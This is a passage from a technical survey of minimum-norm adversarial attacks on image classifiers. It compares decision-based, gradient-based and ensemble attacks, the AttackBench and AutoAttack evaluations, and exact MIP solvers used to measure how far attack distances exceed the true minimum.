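For APGD, the loss may matter as much as the schedule. Cinà and colleagues found that on ImageNet in ℓ2, an implementation using cross-entropy scored 36%, while one using the margin divided by a gap between logits, as in ALMA, scored 96%. They did not isolate the loss as the cause, but cross-entropy, unlike the scaled margin, is sensitive to the scale of the logits.

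In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much any single entry could change while keeping the ℓ1 budget the same. They tested APGD, FMN and SLIDE, another projected-gradient attack for ℓ1, on six combinations of dataset and ordinarily trained network. Limits of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of each attack's success rate and reduced the largest change by a median of 80%. Clipping the finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than enforcing the limit while the attack ran.

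Any perturbation that satisfies such a limit is also allowed without it, so a perfect attack could never do better under the limit. But when Shirian and colleagues limited each change to 4/255, APGD's success rate on an ImageNet transformer with an ℓ1 budget of 20 rose from 63.5% to 67.3%. The unrestricted run had therefore missed existing perturbations on at least 3.8% of the images. FMN, also without the limit, succeeded on 76%. A bisection that relied on APGD's unrestricted result at this budget would have wrongly placed the minimal distance above 20 for at least one image in eight.

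## Attacks that follow the decision boundary

The attacks described so far start at or near the original image and search outwards until the class changes. An attack can also start from an input that the network already misclassifies, however far away, and work inwards. It then has a successful perturbation from the beginning and only has to shorten it. To do this, it bisects the line between that input and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, then moves along the boundary to points closer to the original.

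On the earlier parabola, 1 − x − 8y² = 0, following the boundary can avoid DeepFool's worst error. With the origin as the input and the corner (1, 1) as the starting point, bisection reaches the boundary at (0.30, 0.30), a distance of 0.42 from the input. Moving along the boundary then leads to the nearest point, at distance 0.348, whereas DeepFool returned a point at distance 1.

### The Boundary Attack

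Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack for systems that reveal only the predicted class, with no logits or gradients. An untargeted run starts from random pixel values, redrawn until the network misclassifies them, and a targeted run starts from an image of the target class. The published algorithm has no bisection and simply walks in from the starting image. Each step works as follows:

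1. Draw a random perturbation from a Gaussian distribution and scale its length to δ times the current distance from the original.
2. Project the new point onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current point, so that the distance stays the same.
3. Move towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance.
4. Keep the new point if the network still misclassifies it. Otherwise, stay at the current point.

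The attack adjusts δ and ε as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves in step 2 should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much over that distance, and the attack reduces δ. It reduces ε when too few inward moves succeed, and it has converged when ε approaches zero. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) points out that this kind of random walk has no convergence guarantee.

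The table gives the Boundary Attack's median ℓ2 distance divided by that of each of two gradient-based attacks. Values below 1 mean the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations.

| Network | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | DeepFool, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.28 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 0.71 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.67 | 1.15 | – |
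| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.92 | 1.12 | – |

The Boundary Attack did better than Carlini-Wagner on four of the five networks in the untargeted tests, but on none in the targeted tests. The ImageNet results are weak evidence of the Boundary Attack's accuracy, because DeepFool beat both attacks there. Carlini-Wagner ran with its default settings, which may not have suited these networks.

The Boundary Attack also needed far more queries, using 1.2 million forward passes per image on ResNet-50, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes and DeepFool used 44 passes in total. But it uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. When Brendel and colleagues ran it on networks with defensive distillation, its median distance was only 8% larger than without the defence on MNIST and 52% larger on CIFAR-10.

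### The Brendel-Bethge attack

With access to gradients, an attack can calculate a good step along the boundary instead of guessing one. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, built such an attack, now usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack or BB. Let x be the original image, z the current point and m the margin function. BB chooses the step s that minimises

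‖z + s − x‖ₚ

under three conditions:

- **Linearised boundary:** m(z) + ∇m(z)·s = 0, so the new point lies on the boundary if m is linear between z and z + s.
- **Trust region:** ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, which keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to be reasonable.
- **Pixel limits:** z + s stays in [0,1]ⁿ.

For p ≥ 1 this small problem is convex, so BB can find the best step for the linearised boundary. General-purpose solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so BB uses a separate algorithm for each of ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. After each step, BB computes a new gradient and solves the problem again. The user sets only the trust region and does not have to search for a penalty weight.

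On the parabola, with steps of at most 0.1, the distance from the origin falls from 0.419 at (0.30, 0.30) to 0.374, 0.351 and 0.348 over three steps. The final distance is within 0.1% of the minimum.

In the experiments, BB started from the nearest image in the dataset that the network put in a different class (or in the target class) and used up to ten bisection steps to reach the boundary. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks.

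| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, training for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

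Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training. BB's advantage was large on the first two networks and small on most of the others. In ℓ1, EAD's median distances were 1.1 to 5.1 times as large as BB's.

BB came close to its final ℓ2 result after about 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini-Wagner often needed several hundred iterations. These counts leave out the tuning, because the researchers chose the best setting for each query budget afterwards. The distances in the table also came from five repetitions of every setting on every image. Using one setting instead of eight made BB's results about 4% worse, and using one setting with only one repetition made them 15% to 19% worse. Repeated runs on the same image must therefore often have ended at different distances. Public implementations of BB have failed in later benchmarks.

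### How the starting point affects the result

In the earlier three-class example, the boundary consists of two points, x = 4 and x = −1. For the input 0, bisection from x = 10 ends at 4, while bisection from x = −5 ends at −1, the nearest boundary point. No path along the boundary connects the two points. In an image classifier, the corresponding parts of the boundary may be connected, but an attack may have to move away from the original image before it can get closer, and the Boundary Attack rejects such moves.

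In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on a single image. The runs converged to two clearly different perturbations of similar size. They took this as a sign that the attack is stable, which is a fair conclusion about the distance. But the runs also show that the image had at least two local minima, and the attack provides no way to determine which was closer or whether a third was closer still. All the runs presumably started from random noise, so they may have explored only a small part of the boundary.

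*BOSH* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger test of this kind, with about 400 starting points on one MNIST image. The test used Sign-OPT, another attack that uses only the predicted class. It searches over directions from the original image and measures the distance to the boundary in each. The final distances ranged from 1.36 to 1.55, so the worst run overestimated the minimum distance by at least 14%. The Carlini-Wagner results varied less, mostly falling between 1.41 and 1.47, but the best Sign-OPT runs found smaller perturbations, so agreement between runs doesn't show that they have found the minimum.

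Over 100 MNIST images, Sign-OPT's average distance was 1.07 with one start and 0.91 with the best of 100, but the extra starts raised the number of queries per image from about 25,000 to 2.6 million. BOSH uses fewer queries by dropping the least promising runs at intervals and choosing new starting points based on the results so far. It reached an average distance of 0.91 with about 250,000 queries per image and 0.87 with 830,000. Sign-OPT's single-start average was therefore at least 23% above the true minimum average.

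A better starting point can also save queries. *Copy and Paste* (2019) built starting images for targeted Boundary Attacks on ImageNet from the most salient regions of target-class images. This alone reduced the median number of queries needed to reach a fixed distance from 5,485 to 1,541. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) tried several images of the target class and kept the one whose direction led to the closest boundary point. *EvolBA* (2024) reports that attacks have difficulty leaving a poor local solution even with enough queries, so more queries do not reliably make up for a poor start. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most attacks of this kind still start from random noise, random images or a fixed pattern.

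### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack makes little use of the proposals it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses them to estimate the gradient. At a boundary point, it tests many small random perturbations, adds up those that change the class and subtracts those that don't. The sum points roughly in the direction in which the margin function falls fastest. The attack takes a step in this direction, halving the step size until the new point is misclassified, and then bisects between that point and the original input to return to the boundary.

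A single estimate is very noisy. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the typical cosine between the true direction and a nearly identical estimate. With 100 perturbations, this cosine is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 entries. HopSkipJump therefore starts with 100 perturbations and uses more in later iterations.

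Its convergence theorem is for ℓ2 and makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the attack knows the exact gradient.
- The margin function is twice differentiable, and its gradient is Lipschitz within the starting distance of the original.
- The length of the gradient stays above some positive constant on the boundary.
- At iteration t, the step size is the current distance times t^(−q), with q between ½ and 1.

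The angle between the perturbation and the gradient direction at its end point goes to zero, and one minus the cosine of this angle is at most a constant times t^(q−1). So the attack converges to a stationary point, which need not be the nearest boundary point or even a local minimum.

The practical attack doesn't meet all of these conditions, because it estimates the gradient and its initial step size uses q = ½, just outside the permitted range. The smoothness assumption again excludes ReLU networks, whose decision boundary bends where a single neuron switches on or off, as *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) describes. A second theorem covers the estimated direction, but only its average over many random draws. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that targeted HopSkipJump runs "may be trapped in a bad local minimum" because they start from an arbitrary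 image of the target class.

### GeoDA

GeoDA (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) relies on the boundary being nearly flat close to the image. It estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary much as HopSkipJump does, then searches from the original image along this direction until the class changes. This gives a new boundary point for the next iteration. If the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact, one iteration finds the minimal perturbation.

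The table compares median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. The two papers used different images.

| Queries | HopSkipJump paper: Boundary Attack / HopSkipJump | GeoDA paper: Boundary Attack / HopSkipJump / GeoDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 / 9.75 | 47.92 / 14.56 / 11.76 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 24.67 / 4.01 / 3.35 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 / 0.84 | 5.13 / 1.85 / 1.06 |

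HopSkipJump's result at 20,000 queries was more than twice as large in one paper as in the other. That difference is larger than the one between HopSkipJump and GeoDA in the GeoDA paper. Restricting GeoDA's random perturbations to low frequencies reduced its median to 8.16 at 1,000 queries, but had less effect at 20,000, where the median fell to 1.01.

GeoDA's main theorem guarantees more than HopSkipJump's. Let r be the minimal ℓ2 distance and κ a bound on the boundary's curvature. According to the theorem, if κr is less than 1 and the number of queries is unlimited, GeoDA's distances converge to r, and in the limit the excess over r shrinks by a constant factor at each iteration.

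As stated, this can't be true for every starting point. The two boundaries in the three-class example have no curvature, but if GeoDA starts on the right, every search leads back to 4. The proof excludes such cases by modelling the boundary as a single circular arc of radius R = 1/κ and assuming that the search direction is already close to the best one, with tan²θ ≤ 0.2R/r for the angle θ between them. In this model, each iteration multiplies the excess by (r/R)² in the limit, although the paper prints a smaller factor, apparently because of a sign error. The theorem doesn't cover the parabola, whose curvature of 16 at the tip makes κr about 5.6.

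Reza and colleagues found that the decision boundary has low curvature around images in untargeted attacks but often has higher curvature in targeted attacks. Where the boundary curves sharply, a search along its estimated perpendicular may miss a narrow adversarial region.

For a limited number of queries, Rahmati and colleagues also bound the error after T iterations. With a chosen probability, the excess is at most

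λᵀ(r₀ − r) + γ Σ λᵀ⁻ⁱ rᵢ / √Nᵢ,

where λ is the convergence factor, r₀ the starting distance, and rᵢ and Nᵢ the distance and number of queries at iteration i. Nobody can calculate this from a run of the attack, because r and λ are unknown. The bound would be too loose to help even if they were known. The constant γ is at least about the square root of the number of entries, or 388 for an ImageNet photograph. If GeoDA spent all 20,000 queries on its last iteration, that iteration's term alone would still be 2.7 times the distance itself.

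Xu and colleagues state a bound for a newer attack, ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to the search over directions. Under what they call standard assumptions, the expected gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T². The general method they adapt has convergence rates for smooth, convex functions. The problem is not convex for an image with two separate local minima, like the one in the repetition test.

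## Cost and accuracy under equal computing budgets

Most of the comparisons so far gave each attack a different amount of computation. The Carlini-Wagner attack may use 156,000 queries on an image for which DDN uses 200, so it can be hard to tell whether a smaller distance comes from a better method or from more computation. AttackBench, published in 2025, limits every attack to 2,000 queries per image.

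### How AttackBench works

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks. Many of them exist in several software libraries and for several norms, and counting each version separately for each norm gives 102 implementations. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, and the more successful ones also on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 images. The paper reports 815 experiments, but those it lists (510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet) add up to 650.

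Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one has no defence, one was trained for certified robustness, and two were trained with different forms of adversarial training. The fifth uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. This makes the gradients a poor guide to how the network behaves on nearby inputs, but adversarial examples still exist.

The attacks ran with their default settings, and any wrong class counted as a success. A wrapper around the network counted the passes for each image. After 2,000 passes it returned the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack could keep running but made no more progress. The wrapper also kept the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return the last one tried. Attacks that require a fixed perturbation size ran at ten sizes per image, doubling or halving the size until they had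 one success and one failure and then bisecting between the two.

### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks achieve together. For each image, take the smallest distance that any attack found. The largest of these distances is ε₀, the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Write ρ for the network's ordinary accuracy, A for the area under the attack's robustness curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* for the area under the best curve. The optimality score is

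(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ leaves the robust accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0%. An attack that matches the smallest known distance on every image scores 100%. The scores below are averages over the networks for each dataset.

Suppose we run two attacks on four images, all of which the network classifies correctly, so ρ = 1. The area under each attack's curve is then its average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀.

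| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 0.8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 83% |
| Attack B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.575 | 75% |
| Smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100% |

For attack A, the calculation is (0.8 − 0.55) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 83%.

An attack that scores 100% matches the best attack in the pool on every image, but it may not have found the minimal distances. Suppose a third attack joins the pool and finds distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Now ε₀ is 0.4 and A* is 0.25, so attack A's score falls to 33% and attack B's to 17%, although neither attack has changed. Without the third attack, a reader could not tell from the scores that the other two were so far from the minimum.

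The score is also not a percentage error. If the smallest known distances for four images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an attack whose distances are all 50% too large scores 58%. If the largest distance were 8 instead of 0.8, the same attack would score 97%, because ε₀ would rise to 8 and the errors on the other three images would be small relative to it. On a real test set, ε₀ depends on the single most robust image, so an attack can score in the high nineties despite sizeable errors on typical images.

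### The leading attacks

The table lists the three highest scores for each norm, as percentages. BIM is the iterative gradient sign method, adapted to each norm. VFGA is a fast ℓ0 attack that stops early.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted APGD 94.8 |
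| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9, targeted APGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

Only ℓ0 has a clear winner. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks are within about two points of each other. The ImageNet scores are mostly higher, but this may be partly because the pool was smaller (nine implementations instead of 42 in ℓ2) and therefore easier to match.

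*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) names σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that did consistently well on both datasets. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, however, APGD took three times as long as PDPGD and scored less than one point higher. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so its length does not determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size.

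### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool scored 40.6% in ℓ2 and 46.8% in ℓ∞, among the worst attacks in both norms, but it was also among the fastest. On the undefended network, it took about 160 queries and a twelfth of DDN's running time.

Cinà and colleagues also list the scores for each network. Those below are for ℓ2 and come from one library, Foolbox.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | DDN |
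|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67 | 96 | 98 |
| Training for certified robustness | 58 | 58 | 89 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27 | 77 | 98 |
| k-winners-take-all | 1 | 67 | 83 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50 | 94 | 97 |

DeepFool's failure on k-winners-take-all lowers its average, but without that network the average would still be only about 50%.

Carlini-Wagner's average in ℓ2 was between 65% and 82%, depending on the library. The 62.5% in the published table of worst attacks is for ℓ∞. The attack performs poorly because its search for the penalty weight c has to fit into 2,000 queries. That allows 1,000 steps, about as many as Carlini and Wagner's optimiser needed to converge for one value of c. Dividing them evenly among the usual nine values leaves about 111 steps each, and runs this short can make the bisection adjust c in the wrong direction.

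A single fixed value of c would not suit every dataset either. When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps, they set c to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

The gap between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner was much smaller in earlier papers. Rony and colleagues measured almost equal median distances on CIFAR-10, and Matyasko and Chau found only a modest difference on ordinary networks. Unequal budgets can't explain the smaller gap, because Carlini-Wagner had far more computation. Rony and colleagues allowed it 90,000 steps and DeepFool 100. DeepFool would also have gained little from a larger budget, since it stops once the class changes.

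The choice of networks is a better explanation. Rony and colleagues' near-tie came from a plain convolutional network, while AttackBench's undefended network is a Wide ResNet. The SuperDeepFool experiments had shown that DeepFool's perturbations point in nearly the right direction on a small early network but not on a Wide ResNet. AttackBench's other four networks have defences, and DeepFool did far worse than Carlini-Wagner on three of them. The summary measure may also matter, because the area under the curve partly reflects how badly an attack does on its worst images, which a median distance does not.

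### The same attack in different libraries

The ART library's version of APGD scored 26% in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for the original code. ART's extra random starts may explain only part of that difference, because the 90.9% comes from a variant of APGD designed for ℓ1, and ART is not listed among the libraries that have it. The comparison is fairer in ℓ2, where ART's version averaged about 72% and the original 93%, and in ℓ∞, where they averaged 77.5% and 97.5%.

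Other attacks varied even more between libraries. In ℓ2, BIM averaged about 88% in Foolbox and 23% in ART. FMN averaged 91% in AdvLib, a library by some of AttackBench's developers, and 54% in Foolbox. These differences are much larger than those between the leading attacks. Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner also waste queries by computing the gradients of two logits separately, when a single backward pass could give the gradient of their difference.

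Cinà and colleagues also found outright coding errors:

- The original Brendel-Bethge (BB) code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library can crash on a batch because of an indexing error.
- Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during the projection step.

BB's results are weak evidence of how well the method itself works. On the undefended network in ℓ2, Foolbox's version succeeded on 5.4% of the images, but the network already misclassified 5.2% without any attack. The run used 634 forward passes and no backward passes, so BB apparently never started following the boundary. On the network with adversarial training for unseen attacks, BB succeeded on 82% of the images and scored 78.5%. It also did well in the σ-zero experiments, where it started from a misclassified image.

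Some published scores for attacks that mostly failed can't be right. TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass on the undefended network and succeeded only on images that were already misclassified. By definition its score should be 0, but the appendix lists 66%. BB also succeeded too rarely on that network for its listed score of 26.5% to be possible. Most of the leading attacks succeeded on nearly every image, so this problem should matter little for them.

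On the project's website, Cinà, Rony, Pintor and their co-authors warn that faulty attack code may have inflated published results. Testing a new defence with faulty code would overstate the defence's robustness, and using such code as the baseline for a new attack would overstate the attack's advantage.

### AutoAttack

No single attack in AttackBench scored 100% for any norm, which means that different attacks did best on different images. Researchers therefore combine attacks into ensembles. The standard one is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It tests one fixed budget and counts an image as broken if any of four attacks succeeds:

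- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a scaled margin similar to ALMA's, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, and up to 5,000 queries.

Testing an image takes about 9,700 queries if all four attacks fail, but at most about 200 if the first one succeeds. The average number of queries per image therefore depends on how robust the network is.

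Targeting particular classes can make an attack much stronger. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, APGD with the scaled margin reduced robust accuracy to 48.4% with five untargeted starts and to 35.9% with nine targeted runs. Combining different kinds of attack also protects against one of them failing completely. On k-winners-take-all, FAB alone found no adversarial examples, so robust accuracy stayed at the ordinary accuracy of 79.3%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 32.3%.

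Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without tuning it for any of them. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8.

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds the combination automatically from the same kinds of attack, but it also works at a single budget.

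### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues built ensembles that return a distance for every image and so trace the entire robustness curve. They collected 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, and used 17 to design the ensembles and 13 to test them. They attacked each network on 1,000 images in each norm.

Scionis and colleagues used a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. Besides the ordinary run, an attack could have runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, in most cases, five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries. The researchers recorded how the distances fell during every run, so they could calculate the score of any combination without running the attacks again.

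The greedy selection starts with no attacks. At each step, it compares every way of adding queries to a run, in multiples of 100, and chooses the one that raises the average optimality score most per added query. It repeats this until the budget is used up. For example, it would choose a gain of 2 points for 100 queries over a gain of 4 points for 400. The ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries are stages of the same process, so a user can start with the smallest and extend it later.

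An attack that does well alone may add little to an ensemble. DDN led AttackBench in ℓ2 but received no queries in Scionis and colleagues' ℓ2 ensemble, where PDGD received about half of the 12,000 queries. In the ℓ0 ensemble, σ-zero and its variants received 8,500 queries.

The next table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The last column is the average difference in robust accuracy at the standard budget for each dataset. A negative number means the ensemble was stronger.

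| Norm | AutoAttack, average score | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Networks where the larger ensemble scored at least as high | Difference in robust accuracy, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ensemble's advantage over AutoAttack is clearest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy at the standard ℓ2 perturbation budget was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard perturbation budget, and the ensemble matched or beat it on only five of the 13 networks. AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version to compare against. The ensemble's ℓ0 scores at 12,000 queries were between 98.1% and 99.8%.

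The comparison of scores is not entirely even. AutoAttack does not produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker, which could account for part of the small difference in ℓ∞. At the standard ℓ2 budget, AutoAttack also used between 372 and 7,006 queries per image on the test networks, often fewer than the larger ensemble.

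Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing defences. If a new defence's curve with 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve with 12,000, they argue, the new one is less robust and needs no further testing. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve. But the established defence's curve is also only an upper limit on its true curve, so the test shows which defence looks worse under these attacks but can't prove which is less robust.

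The pool is also limited to attacks that use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly evaluate defences that hide or distort gradients, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

### The methods side by side

The table summarises the methods covered so far. The query counts are for datasets with ten classes, except in the last row. The scores measure accuracy relative to the best attacks in the pool. They are averages over AttackBench's five CIFAR-10 networks with at most 2,000 queries, using one of the better implementations of each attack.

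| Method | Typical queries per image | Score by norm | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 100–180 | ℓ2 41%, ℓ∞ 47% | Stops as soon as the class changes, often in a poor direction |
| SuperDeepFool | 50–100 | not tested | Can stop at a boundary point that is not the nearest |
| FAB | 300 per start | ℓ1 67%, ℓ2 75%, ℓ∞ 78% | Found almost nothing on k-winners-take-all |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16,000–156,000 | ℓ2 82%, ℓ∞ 63% | The search for c needs many queries |
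| EAD | about 6,000 | ℓ1 70% | Also has to search for c |
| ALMA | 200–2,000 | ℓ1 70%, ℓ2 76% | Uneven: in ℓ2, 99% with no defence but 38% on k-winners-take-all |
| PDGD and PDPGD | 1,000 per start | ℓ0 39%, ℓ1 93%, ℓ2 92%, ℓ∞ 91% | Weak in ℓ0 |
| DDN | 200–2,000 | ℓ2 93% | Works only in ℓ2 |
| FMN | 2,000 | ℓ0 85%, ℓ1 90%, ℓ2 91%, ℓ∞ 90% | Sensitive to its settings |
| σ-zero | 2,000 | ℓ0 98% | Works only in ℓ0 |
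| APGD with a search over budgets | 1,500–2,000 | ℓ1 91%, ℓ2 93%, ℓ∞ 98% | A missed perturbation at one budget misleads the rest of the search |
| Brendel-Bethge | up to 2,000 | no reliable score | Needs a misclassified starting point, and public code often fails |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA | 20,000 to over a million | not tested | Use no gradients, and the result depends on the starting point |

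## How close the attacks come to the exact minimum

AttackBench only compares attacks with one another. To measure how much an attack overestimates the minimal distance, researchers need an exact solver, a program that uses the network's weights to find that distance and proves it is minimal, to within a set precision. Studies from 2017 and 2023 used exact solvers to check attack distances image by image, on networks far smaller than those in common use.

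### How an exact solver works

A ReLU network is linear except at its ReLU units, each of which switches between two formulas. Write z for a unit's input and y for its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode the unit with a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

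- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The pixel limits and the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score are also linear. For ℓ∞, the solver minimises an extra variable ε that must be at least as large as every pixel's change. The ℓ1 version needs one such variable per pixel, and the ℓ2 version has a quadratic objective.

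With k units that could be on or off, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of zeros and ones, but the solver does not have to try them all. It can let some of the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a looser problem that is easy to solve. If the looser problem has no solution within the radius, none of the combinations it covers has one either, and the solver discards them together. Once it has ruled out every combination, it has proved that no perturbation within the radius succeeds.

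Some solvers only determine whether a successful perturbation exists within a given radius, so researchers use bisection to get a distance. The search starts with the range from zero to the attack distance, and the solver tests the midpoint. If it finds a successful perturbation, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and if it proves that none exists, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. In the earlier three-class example, the attack distance was 4 and the minimal distance was 1. The solver would find a perturbation within radius 2 and again within radius 1, then prove that none exists within 0.5 or 0.75. Twelve tests narrow the range from 4 to less than 0.001. The lower end is always a certified lower bound, so a run that stops early still bounds the minimal distance from both sides.

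These proofs apply to the network as the solver models it, and a deployed network may round its arithmetic differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes MNIST networks with a hidden component that reacts to numerical precision. Their accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Leading verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks could run. The researchers deliberately made these networks sensitive to precision, so ordinary ones probably behave much more consistently.

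### The Carlini-Wagner attack on a very small network

Carlini and colleagues ran the bisection with Reluplex, an early exact solver that splits a problem in two whenever it has to determine whether a unit is on or off. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Reluplex could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. They therefore used a small MNIST network, with three layers of 24 units and 97% accuracy, and an adversarially trained version of it. They took ten digits and aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 runs per network and norm.

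The table covers only the runs that finished. The last column is the average percentage by which the solver reduced the attack distance.

| Network and norm | Runs finished | Attack distance | Minimal distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary training, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
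| Adversarial training, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The reductions appear to be percentages of the attack distance, so the over-estimates relative to the exact minimum are slightly larger, at about 13% in ℓ∞ and 7% in ℓ1 on the adversarially trained network. Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from the six ℓ1 runs on the ordinary network. On the adversarially trained network, the average ℓ1 distance fell by only about 1%, although the average reduction per run was 6.3%, so the largest relative errors must have occurred where the distances were small.

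Individual errors could be much larger than the averages. In many runs, the attack over-estimated the minimal distance by 43% to 67%. For one image of a 9, the over-estimate ranged from 27% to 89%, depending on the target class.

On the ordinary network in ℓ∞, the solver ran out of time on 52 of the 90 runs. The published averages imply that these runs had an average attack distance of about 0.078, nearly twice that of the finished runs, so the 11.6% comes mainly from images that were easy to attack. The solver had shortened the unfinished distances by only about 2% when it stopped, but it might have found much smaller perturbations with more time, so it's unclear whether the missing runs would have raised or lowered the average reduction. The result for the adversarially trained network is more reliable because 81 runs finished, and its average reduction was the same.

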